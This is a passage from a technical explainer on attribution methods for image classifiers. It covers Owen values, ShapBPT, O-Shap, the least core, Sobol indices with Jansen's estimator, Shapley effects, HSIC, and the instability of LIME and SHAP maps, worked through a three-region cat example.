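| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Owen values, A grouped with B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
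| Owen values, B grouped with C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

When A and B are grouped, C comes either before both or after both. It comes last half of the time, so it gets half the credit, and A and B get a quarter each. C looks twice as important as A or B only because of the tree, since the classifier treats all three regions alike.

The tree of regions depends on where the middle of the photograph falls. If the first cut leaves the ear on one side and both eyes on the other, the ear gets a larger share than either eye. Cropping the photograph so that the first cut runs between the eyes could double one eye's share and halve the ear's.

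Every tree gives the three-region cat the same values, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, because its eyes interact only with each other, and in any pair of regions each comes first in half of the orders whatever the tree. Shapley and Owen values also agree for linear models, according to SHAP's documentation. The tree matters only when the effect of three or more regions together differs from what single regions and pairs would predict. This probably happens often with image classifiers that look for whole objects.

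One advantage of grouping is that a group gets the credit it would have had as a single feature, and the documentation presents this as one of the explainer's main strengths. Suppose a classifier needs both an eye and an ear, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If we cut the eye into nine pieces and the classifier needs them all, each of the ten necessary pieces has a Shapley value of 1/10, and the eye's total rises to 9/10. With Owen values and the nine pieces in one group, the eye and the ear still get 1/2 each. But the advantage depends on the groups being real parts of the picture, unlike a rectangle that contains half an eye and some sofa.

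### Trees that follow the image

ShapBPT, the version of SHAP by Rashid and colleagues, keeps the recursion and the budget but changes the tree. Instead of cutting from the top, it builds from the bottom. Each pixel starts as its own region, and the program repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance until one region covers the image. The distance is

(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

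for the region that the merger would create. The colour range is the gap between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, and the program adds up the squares for the three channels. If merging an eye with fur produces nine times the colour range of merging fur with fur, the distance is 81 times as large for regions of the same size and shape. The eye therefore stays separate until late in the process. The area term stops one region from swallowing its neighbours one by one, which would make the tree lopsided.

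The record of mergers, read from the top down, is a tree whose cuts tend to follow edges. This can isolate an object in fewer levels, which saves runs because each further level roughly quadruples the number needed. If isolating an object takes four levels instead of six, a complete tree needs 172 runs instead of 2,732. The colour term matters most. On 100 images, with a budget of 100 runs each, removing it lowered the best overlap with the object's outline by 24%, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by 4%.

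Rashid and colleagues describe Owen values as an approximation of Shapley values and say that theirs converge faster than SHAP's. But the two methods use different trees, which lead to different Owen values, so their maps would still differ after more runs. Faster convergence here means that the map settles on the object sooner. It does not show which tree's shares are closer to the Shapley values.

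O-Shap also uses the classifier to build the tree. It first finds edges with a standard edge detector and treats each enclosed area as a segment. It then runs the classifier on each segment alone, with the rest of the picture set to a mean value, and merges neighbours whose scores are similar. It aims for a tree in which, if the classifier classifies a region as a dog, it also classifies every larger region containing it as a dog. Rectangles can break this rule when a larger rectangle adds distracting background.

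The proof that O-Shap's trees satisfy the rule assumes that a merged segment's score is about the average of its parts' scores. This need not be true for neural networks. In the cat example, an eye alone scores 0.7 and the ear alone scores 0.3, but together they score 0.9 rather than the average, 0.5.

The paper also overstates its case against plain Shapley values by claiming that the dummy axiom gives zero to pixels that are redundant as long as their neighbours are visible. The axiom applies only to pixels that add nothing in any context, even when their neighbours are hidden. Each of the cat's eyes is redundant when the other is visible, yet each still gets 0.3.

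O-Shap's results are mixed. On photographs with outlined objects, its average overlap with the outline was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for the method the paper calls SHAP. For agreement with the boxes drawn around the objects, O-Shap scored 0.47 and SHAP scored 0.61.

### Do Shapley values reward distracting backgrounds?

Averaging can also mislead, because a region may help the classifier when little else is visible but hurt it in the complete picture. *Seeing Through Distractions*, an October 2026 paper, calls such a region a contextual distractor. Shapley values give equal weight to every number of other visible regions, from none to all. If a patch of background adds 4 to the logit on its own, subtracts 1 in the complete picture, and declines steadily in between, its Shapley value is 1.5. The map therefore shows the patch as evidence for the class, although removing it from the photograph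 would raise the logit.

The paper proposes an alternative from game theory, the least core. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in S are visible, minus the score of the fully hidden image. The least core chooses shares that add up to v for the full image and give every set S a total of at least v(S) − ε, with the slack ε as small as possible. If hiding a distractor raises the score, the other regions must together receive at least that higher score minus ε. The distractor's share is therefore at most its effect in the complete image, which is negative, plus ε.

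This doesn't repeat occlusion's failure on redundant regions. For the three-region cat, the smallest possible slack is 0.3, and the only shares that satisfy all the conditions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values. But for f = abc, any non-negative shares that add up to 1 satisfy the conditions, including 1 for A and 0 for B and C. A user needs a further rule to choose among them, such as picking the most even division.

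The paper proves that the least core gives a distractor less credit than the Shapley value does, under conditions that are stricter than they look. In the example with the steady decline, the patch scores 4 alone, so its share must be at least 4 − ε, but it can be at most −1 + ε. Both can hold only if ε is at least 2.5, which makes the upper limit at least 1.5, the Shapley value. The proof guarantees less credit only when the region keeps raising the score until most of the picture is visible and then lowers it.

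In the paper's first experiment, the researchers trained a network on dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. On cat pictures, the marker raised the cat score when little of the animal was visible, perhaps because it ruled out a bird, and lowered the score when the cat was clearly visible. In most of the 100 cat pictures tested, Shapley values gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

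The experiment only weakly supports the theory, because the least core has a condition for every possible mask and the researchers could use only a sample. They drew 6,400 masks on a grid of 64 patches by tossing a coin for each patch. The condition that limits the marker's credit comes from the one mask that hides the marker and shows everything else. That mask was almost certainly not in the sample, so some other condition must have produced the difference.

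The second experiment used natural photographs, with 354 distractors for one network and 108 for another. The researchers kept only regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a context that already showed much of the stove lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60 and its least-core share was 0.85. For a flag on a flagpole, the Shapley value was 3.76 and the least-core share was 1.77.

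Neither method gave the fire or the flag a negative share, so neither map shows that these regions can lower the score. The Shapley values do reflect an association the network has learned between fire and stoves, which someone looking for shortcuts would want to know about. The paper recommends the least core as a complement to Shapley values, and suggests that a large difference between the two may point to a shortcut. A quicker check for a suspicious region is to hide it in the otherwise complete picture, which takes one extra run and shows whether the region raises or lowers the score in that picture.

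### Which guarantees survive a limited budget

Users of SHAP get the axioms in full only if the program computes the values exactly, which it almost never does for a photograph.

The partition explainer and Kernel SHAP always preserve efficiency. The partition explainer divides a rectangle's share between its halves at each cut without changing the total, and Kernel SHAP imposes the total as a constraint. But a correct total doesn't show that the division is right. If limited to two runs, the partition explainer would spread the cat's 0.8 evenly over every pixel, and the shares would still add up. In Kernel SHAP, if sampling error makes one region's share too large, the constraint forces the shares of others to be too small.

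The dummy property fails when an uncut rectangle contains both the object and some background, because the background gets part of the credit. Symmetry also fails if one of two equally important regions lies in a rectangle that the program has cut and the other lies in one it has not. Even with an unlimited budget, the tree preserves symmetry only in a weaker form. For example, the shares for f = abc are unequal.

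Consistency can also fail. Suppose the left half of an image contains two regions of equal size, i, which adds nothing, and j, which adds 0.4, while the right half adds 0.5. The budget allows the program to divide only one half further. It divides the right half and spreads the left half's 0.4 evenly, so i gets 0.2. If the classifier changes so that j adds 0.6, the program divides the left half instead, and i gets 0. The share of i falls by 0.2, although i adds nothing in either case.

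Linearity also fails, because the program may cut different rectangles for the sum of two scores than for each score separately. Kernel SHAP keeps linearity if it uses the same masks each time, because its shares are then weighted sums of the scores.

SHAP's *Partition explainer* page says that the program often leaves credit on uncut groups, which is acceptable for images because it makes sense to credit a connected area. The page also says that with no limit on max_evals, the partition explainer gives the same answer as the package's exact and permutation explainers. This holds when all three use the same tree, so their shared answer is the Owen values for that tree.

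## Sobol indices: how much of the score's variance a region accounts for

SHAP divides the difference between the full image's score and the fully hidden image's score among the regions. The Sobol method measures how the score varies across images between these two, with each region faded by a random amount.

The mathematics behind Sobol indices comes from engineering. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) proved that any reasonable function splits into effects of single inputs, pairs of inputs and larger groups. *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) added an index that counts an input's interactions as well as its separate effect.

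A derivative measures a model's sensitivity at one point. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) contrasts this with "global" indices, which cover the whole range of the inputs and describe the model rather than one of its solutions. Fel and colleagues applied these indices to a single photograph by treating the mask values as the inputs, so their analysis covers the whole range of masks but explains only one image. The method is still used, for instance in the 2025 comparison of explanations for deepfake detectors.

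### Splitting the score into separate effects

For an image with d regions and mask values m₁ to m_d, the decomposition is

f = f₀ + sum of f_i(m_i) + sum of f_ij(m_i, m_j) + … + one term for all d regions together

Here f₀ is the average score over all masks. The term f_i is the average score when region i has the value m_i, minus f₀. The term f_ij is the average score when regions i and j have the values m_i and m_j, minus f₀, f_i and f_j. There are 2^d terms. If the mask values are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up to the variance of the score. Statisticians call this decomposition a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance).

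In the three-region cat, let a, b and c each take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The formula for the score becomes

f = 0.65 + 0.3(a − ½) + 0.3(b − ½) + 0.2(c − ½) − 0.6(a − ½)(b − ½)

This is the same function, rearranged around its average of 0.65. The last term describes how one eye can substitute for the other. A value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the terms' variances are 0.3²/12 = 0.0075 for each eye, 0.2²/12 = 0.0033 for the ear and 0.6²/144 = 0.0025 for the pair of eyes. They add up to 0.0208.

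Dividing each variance term by their sum gives Sobol indices of 0.36 for each eye, 0.16 for the ear and 0.12 for the interaction between the eyes.

### First-order and total index

The first-order index of a region is the share of variance from its own term alone:

S_i = Var(average score for a given m_i) ÷ Var(f)

The total index adds every interaction that involves the region:

T_i = average of Var(f when only m_i varies) ÷ Var(f)

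Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, explains the first-order index as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the value of input i. The total index is the share that would remain if we knew every input except i.

Each eye has a first-order index of 0.36 and a total index of 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. The ear has 0.16 for both, since its effect doesn't depend on the eyes. The totals are not percentages of a whole. They add up to 1.12 because the 0.12 from the interaction between the eyes is counted in each eye's total. First-order indices add up to 1 only if there are no interactions, and here they add up to 0.88.

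Fel and colleagues use the total index for their maps, but comparing it with the first-order index can be informative. In their picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears have a much higher total index than first-order index, because they matter mainly when an eye is visible. Fel and colleagues describe the first-order index as an approximation of occlusion, which is misleading, because the index averages over all states of the other regions instead of keeping them fully visible. For each of the cat's eyes, the first-order index is 0.36, but occlusion gives 0.

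### The mask distribution is part of the definition

The indices depend on how we choose the masks. Here are the results for the cat with uniform fading, with on/off masks that show each region half of the time, and with on/off masks that show each region nine times out of ten:

| | Uniform, 0 to 1 | On/off, shown 50% | On/off, shown 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, each eye | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
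| First-order, ear | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Interaction of the eyes | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Total, each eye | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Total, ear | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Moving from uniform fading to fair-coin masks triples the variance of each mask value, from 1/12 to 1/4. This triples the variance of the single-region terms but multiplies that of the pair term by nine, so interactions account for a larger share of the score's variance. When masks show most of the image, the ear moves above the eyes in the ranking, because both eyes are rarely hidden at once. LIME's ranking changed in the same way when its kernel gave more weight to nearly complete images.

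With uniform fading on an 11 by 11 grid, the average of a mask's 121 values has a standard deviation of only 0.026. Nearly every perturbed image is therefore a patchwork with an average visibility between 42% and 58%. The indices describe how the classifier responds to these images, and may be a poor guide to how it responds to images close to the original photograph.

In an experiment with text, the number of words removed at a time affected the quality of the explanations. Fel and colleagues explained classifiers of film reviews by removing words at random, half of them on average. They then tested how far the classifier's score fell when they deleted the most important words, using a measure on which lower is better. For BERT, a standard language model, the better of their two versions got 0.598, while removing one word at a time got 0.531. With masks that removed far fewer words, their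 result improved to 0.527. They suggest that removing half the words too often deletes the ones that decide how a review is classified.

### Jansen's estimator, step by step

With 121 regions, there are too many masks to average over them all, so the Sobol method estimates the indices from a sample. Researchers call its two basic sets of masks A and B, but we call them P and Q to avoid confusion with the cat's regions.

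1. Draw N masks for P and another N for Q.
2. For each region i, make a mixed set R(i) by copying P and replacing only region i's values with those from Q.
3. Apply all the masks to the image and run the classifier on the results.
4. Calculate V, the variance of the N scores from P.
5. Calculate the indices by Jansen's formulas:

T_i = [sum over j of (f(P_j) − f(R(i)_j))²] ÷ (2N × V)

S_i = 1 − [sum over j of (f(Q_j) − f(R(i)_j))²] ÷ (2N × V)

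The formulas work because the squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is, on average, twice its variance. Masks P_j and R(i)_j differ only in region i, so half their squared difference in score, averaged over j, measures the variance that region i causes while the others stay fixed, which is the numerator of the total index. Masks Q_j and R(i)_j share only region i, so the same calculation measures the variance that remains once region i is known. Dividing that by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the first-order index.

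One row of masks for the cat might look like this:

| Mask | a | b | c | Score | Half the squared difference from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.512 | |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.672 | |
| R(eye A) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.728 | 0.0233 |
| R(eye B) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.608 | 0.0046 |
| R(ear) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.432 | 0.0032 |

Over many rows, the last column averages 0.0100 for each eye and 0.0033 for the ear. Dividing these averages by the score's variance of 0.0208 gives the totals of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.16. A single row can be far from the average, as it is here for both eyes.

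Sets P and Q need N runs each, and each of the d mixed sets needs another N, which makes N(d + 2) runs altogether. The total index uses Q's mask values but not its scores, so someone who wants only that index could skip the N runs for Q. With 121 regions, this saves less than 1% of the runs.

If a region has no effect on the score, every difference in the formula for T_i is zero, so the region's estimated total index is exactly zero, however small the sample. RISE and SHAP's partition explainer do not guarantee a value of zero for such a region.

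Jansen's formula is one of many for the total index. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of them on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and about 10 to 1,000 runs. Jansen's was among the best, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. Four of the others had medians of about 0.35 or lower, and some often returned impossible values below 0 or above 1. The test probably favors Jansen's formula a little, because the researchers used the same formula with more runs to calculate the "true" indices. The test functions had no interactions among more than three inputs, while a neural network may have many such interactions.

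### Masks spread evenly instead of drawn at random

Random values cluster, so if we draw 32 of them between 0 and 1 and divide the range into 32 equal slots, about 12 slots will be empty on average. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling uses sequences designed to fill such gaps. A sequence might start ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛, ⅝, with each new value landing in a gap left by the earlier ones. Fel and colleagues use a Sobol sequence, invented by the same mathematician as the indices. For each region, exactly one of the first 32 values falls in each slot.

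Jansen compared ordinary random points with a randomly scrambled Sobol sequence on a function of two inputs. With 1,024 rows, the typical error of a main-effect variance was 55% of its value for the random points and 29% for the Sobol sequence. Random sampling would need about 3.6 times as many runs to reach 29%.

The gain from quasi-random points may be smaller for images. An 11 by 11 grid needs points with 242 coordinates, 121 each for P and Q, and 32 points can't evenly cover the combinations of so many coordinates. Puy and colleagues found that quasi-random points usually gave estimates closer to the true indices, but they cite earlier work in which random points did better on functions with strong high-order interactions.

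An unscrambled sequence is also not random, so it produces the same masks and the same map every time, even if the map is inaccurate. Jansen recommends scrambling the sequence at random, which keeps the points evenly spread but lets the user repeat the estimate and see how much it changes.

### Choosing the grid and the number of masks

The user sets the number of grid cells, d, and the number of masks in each set, N, which Fel and colleagues call the number of designs. With their choice of N = 32, a 224 by 224 image needs:

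| Grid | Cells | Cell width in pixels | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 56 | 576 |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 32 | 1,632 |
| 8 by 8 | 64 | 28 | 2,112 |
| 11 by 11 | 121 | about 20 | 3,936 |
| 16 by 16 | 256 | 14 | 8,256 |

The cost grows in proportion to the number of cells, not with its square as in SHAP's partition explainer.

Even with 3,936 runs, each cell's total index comes from only 32 squared differences. If the differences followed a normal distribution and the masks were random, the standard error would be about a quarter of the index. The estimate of V comes from 32 scores and has a similar error, but that error doesn't affect the ranking because every index is divided by the same V.

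A finer grid takes more computation and also shifts importance away from large features. Suppose the grid cuts the cat's ear into ten equal pieces, each adding 0.02 to the score, and leaves each eye whole. The ten pieces now fade independently, so the changes they cause in the score partly cancel out, and their combined variance is a tenth of the whole ear's. Each piece gets an index of about 0.002, and the ten together get 0.019 instead of 0.16, while each eye's index rises from 0.48 to 0.56. The classifier hasn't changed, and the ear still adds 0.2 when all of it is visible. SHAP would still give the pieces a total of 0.2.

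A small decisive detail can therefore look more important on a Sobol map than a large area that contributes as much in total. A sky or a lawn spread over 40 cells is particularly likely to look unimportant. A simple check is to run the method again on a coarser grid, where a large feature should get a bigger share.

### An index has no sign and no size

Suppose we change the ear's effect from +0.2c to −0.2c, and raise the constant from 0.1 to 0.3 so that the score can't fall below zero. The ear now counts against "cat", but all the indices stay the same, because squaring removes the sign. A bright cell on the map may therefore be the best evidence for or against the class.

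This matters most for photographs with several objects. If hiding a dog makes the classifier more confident about the cat beside it, the dog gets a high index on the map for "cat". Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version:

signed index = T_i × sign of (score of the full image − score with only region i hidden)

The paper recommends the signed version for pictures with several labelled objects and the unsigned version for pictures with one. The signed version needs d + 1 more runs, which is 122 on the 11 by 11 grid.

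The sign comes from occlusion, which gives zero for each of the cat's eyes, so both disappear from the map and only the ear remains, with 0.16. In a real network the difference would rarely be exactly zero, but if it is tiny, an important region gets its sign almost by chance. A more reliable method could use the runs already made to check whether the score tends to rise when a mask shows more of the region. That would give both eyes a positive sign.

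The indices also don't show how much the score varied. If every effect in the cat's formula were a hundred times smaller, the score would range only from 0.1 to 0.108, but the Sobol map would be identical. SHAP's shares would shrink to 0.003, 0.003 and 0.002. A Sobol map should therefore come with the variance V, or at least the range of scores.

Squaring also exaggerates relative differences between regions. An eye's average effect is 1.5 times the ear's (0.3 against 0.2), but its first-order index is 2.25 times as large.

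### What a zero means

A total index of zero means that the score does not depend on the region for any mask in the range. Sobol′ also proved a version for small values. If a group of inputs has a combined total index T and we freeze them at a randomly chosen setting, the squared error is less than 3T times the variance with a probability of at least one half. For example, if all the background cells together had a total index of 0.02, we could fix their visibility at random and, with the same probability, still predict the score with a squared error below 6% of its variance.

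A region can get a zero from LIME, SHAP and the first-order index and still affect the score. For example, a wink detector might score 1 if exactly one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. With fair-coin masks, revealing an eye raises the score half of the time and lowers it the other half, so its average effect is zero. The eye's LIME slope with equal weights, its Shapley value and its first-order index are therefore all zero. Its total index is 1, because revealing or hiding the eye always changes the score.

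The total index also works well, in principle, for classifiers that need many regions at once, whereas LIME's slopes shrink for these classifiers. If a classifier needs five regions together, each has a total index of 0.52 with fair-coin masks, and the index stays near one half however many regions the classifier needs. But the index is hard to estimate because few pairs of masks are informative. With five regions, a pair is informative about one of them only if the other four are visible and the region itself changes, which happens on average once in 32 pairs. With N = 32, there is a 36% chance that a given region gets no informative pair and an estimate of zero.

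### Shapley effects

Total indices count an interaction once for every region involved, and first-order indices leave it out. In 2014, Art Owen (not the Guillermo Owen behind SHAP's Owen values) applied the Shapley value to variance instead, which divides each interaction equally among its regions. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* named the result the Shapley effect. For independent inputs, *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) gives the formula as

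Shapley effect of i = sum over all groups u containing i of (variance share of u) ÷ (number of regions in u)

Each eye has a Shapley effect of 0.36 + 0.12/2 = 0.42 and the ear has one of 0.16, so the three effects add up to 1. The formula also shows that a Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices, which are 0.36 and 0.48 for an eye.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) describes how to calculate Shapley effects directly, by working through all orderings of the inputs or a random sample of them. The two Sobol indices take less computation and give lower and upper limits for each Shapley effect. If these limits are close together, there is little reason to calculate the effect itself.

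Engineers also use Shapley effects because their inputs are often correlated, and Sobol indices of correlated inputs no longer separate into individual effects and interactions. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), Shapley effects can handle correlated inputs, although they cannot tell a pure interaction from a correlation. The image method avoids correlated inputs by drawing every cell's mask value independently. The values would become correlated if someone chose more natural masks, for example by usually hiding both eyes together.

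Shapley effects and SHAP values have similar names but divide different things. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) connects the two by showing that SHAP also divides the terms of a functional ANOVA. With one fixed replacement, those terms measure changes from the fully hidden image's score instead of from the average score. The cat's on/off score is then 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.6b − 0.6ab + 0.2c, and each eye gets its own 0.6 plus half of the −0.6 the two eyes share, which is 0.3.

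SHAP divides each term's signed value at the full image among the regions, while Shapley effects divide each term's variance over all the masks. For the winking detector, SHAP gives each eye 0 because both eyes are visible in the photograph and the gains and losses cancel. The Shapley effect of each eye is 0.5.

### A successor based on dependence

In Jansen's formulas, each mixed set provides information about only one region, which makes the method expensive. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, developed a version in which every run counts for every region. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The masks are on/off, with each region visible half of the time. In this case the criterion reduces to a simple comparison:

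HSIC of region i = ¼ × (average similarity of two scores when region i is in the same state in both masks − average similarity when it is in different states)

The similarity of scores y and y′ is exp(−(y − y′)² / (2σ²)), with σ set to the median score. It is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. If region i has no influence, the scores are equally similar in both cases and the result is zero. For the cat, the values are about 0.018 for each eye and 0.007 for the ear.

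Novello and colleagues say that their method with p runs gives an error of the same order as Sobol indices with p(d + 2) runs. They used 764 or 1,536 runs per image and report that, with 764, their method was about five times as fast as the Sobol method. Part of this gain probably comes from their grid of 7 by 7 cells. On that grid, the Sobol method at N = 32 needs 1,632 runs, about twice as many as 764, instead of the usual 3,936.

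Like the first-order index, the HSIC of a single region can miss interactions. Both eyes get zero for the winking detector because knowing the state of one eye doesn't help predict the score. To find these interactions, Novello and colleagues calculate the HSIC of a pair of regions and subtract the values for each region alone. With the right similarity measure for masks, the difference measures the interaction. It is about 0.009 for the cat's eyes, more than the ear's value. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and all of them can be evaluated using the same runs.

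In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2 in the paper's units, while the strongest single cell, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. A map of single cells would not show this interaction. The researchers chose this picture and three others because they illustrate interactions well, and say not every image has significant ones.

They also say that total Sobol indices cannot locate interactions. The map alone cannot, but the runs already used to make it are enough to estimate the interaction between the eyes. The masks in R(eye A) and R(eye B) differ only in the two eyes, so half the average squared difference between their scores, divided by V, gives a total index for the pair, 0.84. The interaction is then 0.48 + 0.48 − 0.84 = 0.12. At N = 32, sampling error in the three estimates could easily hide an interaction that small.

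## Why the same image can get different maps: chance, budget and settings

LIME, SHAP and the Sobol method can each produce different maps of the same decision. Papers on explanations call this instability, which covers three separate problems. The first is poor repeatability, where a second run with the same image, classifier and settings gives a different map. The second is sensitivity to settings, where the map changes when the user picks 150 superpixels instead of 50, or hides regions with black instead of blur. The third is sensitivity to small changes to the image, such as a little noise or a crop of a few pixels.

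If two runs use the same image and settings, any difference between their maps is always an error, because it comes only from chance. Changing a setting may legitimately change the map, because it can change what is being tested. For example, painting snow black tests the effect of its brightness, while filling it with its own mean colour tests the effect of its texture. The map should also change if a slightly different image leads the classifier to rely on different regions.

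### Which methods repeat exactly

| Method | Same run repeated | Settings that change the map | Small change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | New masks, new map | Superpixels, replacement, kernel width, number of masks | Superpixel borders can move |
| Kernel SHAP | New masks, new map | Regions, replacement, number of masks | Depends on how the user made the regions |
| SHAP's partition explainer | Same map, except after ties | max_evals, replacement, classes explained together | Cuts cross the object in new places |
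| Sobol, unscrambled sequence | Same map | Grid, number of masks, replacement | Object shifts across the grid |

LIME draws its masks at random, and so does Kernel SHAP when there are too many regions to try every mask. LIME's results can also vary because quickshift takes a random seed (the number that starts a random sequence). In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) fixed quickshift's seed in their tests so that only the masks varied.

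SHAP's partition explainer uses chance only to break ties between rectangles, and the sequence that Fel and colleagues use for the Sobol method isn't random unless the user scrambles it. A LIME user can also make the map repeatable by fixing the seed. Repeatability doesn't make a map more accurate. Fixing the seed hides LIME's sampling error without reducing it, and the partition explainer repeats a coarse map made with 500 runs of the classifier as consistently as a finer one made with 5,000. To see how far off a map might be, the user has to raise the budget, scramble the sequence, shift the image by a few pixels or make some other change.

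Shifting the picture relative to the grid can change the Sobol indices a lot. Suppose the ear of the three-region cat fills one cell of the grid and has a total index of 0.16. If we crop the photograph so that a grid line runs through the middle of the ear, each half gets a total index of only 0.04, as it would on a finer grid.

Superpixels, by contrast, move with the object when it shifts, but noise in the pixels can change their borders. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) cites earlier work in which small changes to an image barely affected the prediction but considerably changed the explanations from LIME and SHAP.

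### How large the sampling error is

LIME estimates its slopes from a sample of masks. The standard error of a slope is the typical distance between this estimate and the value that unlimited masks would give. With fair-coin masks, equal weights and no ridge penalty, it is roughly

standard error ≈ 2 × s ÷ √(N − n − 1)

where N is the number of masks, n is the number of regions, and s is the typical distance between the classifier's scores and the linear formula.

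s comes from interactions between regions, which a linear formula can't express. It isn't measurement noise, because the classifier always gives the same picture the same score. If a classifier were exactly linear, s would be zero and any large enough set of masks would give the same slopes. Strong interactions therefore make LIME maps less faithful and less repeatable.

For the three-region cat, LIME's linear formula misses every score by 0.15, so the standard error of each slope is about 0.03 with 100 masks and 0.01 with 1,000. With 100 masks, LIME would rank the ear (slope 0.2) above a given eye (slope 0.3) in about one run in 100. To reduce its error to half the gap between eye and ear, LIME needs about 75 masks and RISE about 1,500, because LIME's regression accounts for the effects of the other regions, which RISE leaves in as noise.

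The two eyes have equal true slopes, so which one ranks first is random in every run, whatever the budget. Repeatability tests count a change in their order as disagreement, although both orders are equally correct.

A more realistic image might have 60 superpixels, scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an R² of 0.4. Then s is about 0.155, and with 1,000 masks the standard error of a slope is 0.010. Two slopes less than about 0.03 apart can't be reliably ranked. These numbers all come from a single run, so a user can put error bars on a LIME map without running LIME again.

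With a large budget, the error falls with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. With a small budget, the error is larger than this rule predicts. Cutting the number of masks from 1,000 to 100 raises the error from 0.010 to 0.050, a factor of five instead of √10 (about 3.2), because estimating 60 slopes uses up most of the information in 100 scores.

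Dividing the image into more regions makes the estimates less precise in the same way, and it also makes each region's effect smaller. If the cat's ear is split into ten pieces, each with a true slope of 0.02, a standard error of about 0.01 spreads most of the estimates between 0 and 0.04, and chance determines their ranking. This helps explain why the 16-cell grid gave such repeatable results on scanned documents.

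The Sobol method produces repeatable maps but has the same problem. With 32 masks per set, each index has a standard error of about a quarter of its value. For two cells with true indices of 0.03 and 0.02, the estimates would rank them in the wrong order about once in eight runs if the masks were random and the errors independent.

### Why many superpixels flatten the scores

More masks do not help much if they all get nearly the same score. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) showed that this often happens when LIME divides an image into many superpixels.

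LIME decides whether to show each superpixel by a coin toss, so each mask shows about half of them. This share varies less when there are more superpixels. It typically varies by 16 percentage points with 10 superpixels, by 7 with 50 and by 3.5 with 200.

Suppose a dog fills a fifth of a photograph, and the classifier recognises it only when at least 80% of the dog is visible. If LIME divides the image into 50 superpixels, the dog covers 10, and about 55 masks in 1,000 show at least eight of them. With 200 superpixels, the dog covers 40, and only about one mask in 11,000 shows at least 32. A run with 1,000 masks would then most likely never show the classifier a recognisable dog, and all the scores and slopes would be close to zero.

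Rashid and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. They used 1,000 masks and averaged ten runs. With 50 superpixels, some regions clearly stood out. As the number of superpixels rose to 100, 150 and 200, the scores became small and almost uniform.

Scores can also bunch together at the top. In a photograph of an indigo bunting (a small blue bird) divided into 84 superpixels, most scores stayed high when hidden regions were filled with their mean colours, but filling the regions with black spread the scores across the whole range. So a flat map may mean that the replacement removed too little or that the masks removed too much, and a histogram of the scores shows which.

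The researchers measured the effect with two numbers. Range coverage is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the scores, divided by the score of the full image. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by their mean, and a value near zero means that every region looks about equally important. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the images with flat maps were also those with low range coverage. These numbers describe how flat a map is, not how well repeated runs agree, but a flat map is unlikely to repeat well because small sampling errors can reorder nearly equal slopes.

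### How much repeated runs differ in practice

Vermeire and Martens ran LIME and SHAP ten times on each of 100 photographs of cats, with quickshift segments and 1,000 perturbed images per run. They kept only the top few segments from each run and measured similarity as the number of segments that appeared in all ten runs divided by the number that appeared in at least one. LIME averaged 68% and SHAP 60%. The SHAP result applies to its randomly sampled version, which can use segments, not to the partition explainer.

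This measure is strict. If nine runs pick the same two segments and the tenth replaces one of them, the similarity is 33%, because one segment appears in all ten runs and three appear in at least one. Averaging the Jaccard index (shared segments divided by all segments on either list) over every pair of runs would give 87% for the same maps. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

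In a photograph of a chihuahua, divided into 37 segments, the runs disagreed enough to change what a reader would conclude. SHAP's top two segments were on the nose in one run, included part of an eye in another, and were on the forehead in a third. LIME's top two included a piece of the cheek in all three runs, but the other segment was different each time.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared whole maps instead of top segments. They ran LIME with 50 SLIC superpixels on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using five seeds for each. They measured similarity with SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two pictures and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. Maps of the same photograph from different seeds had an average SSIM of 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet, another standard network.

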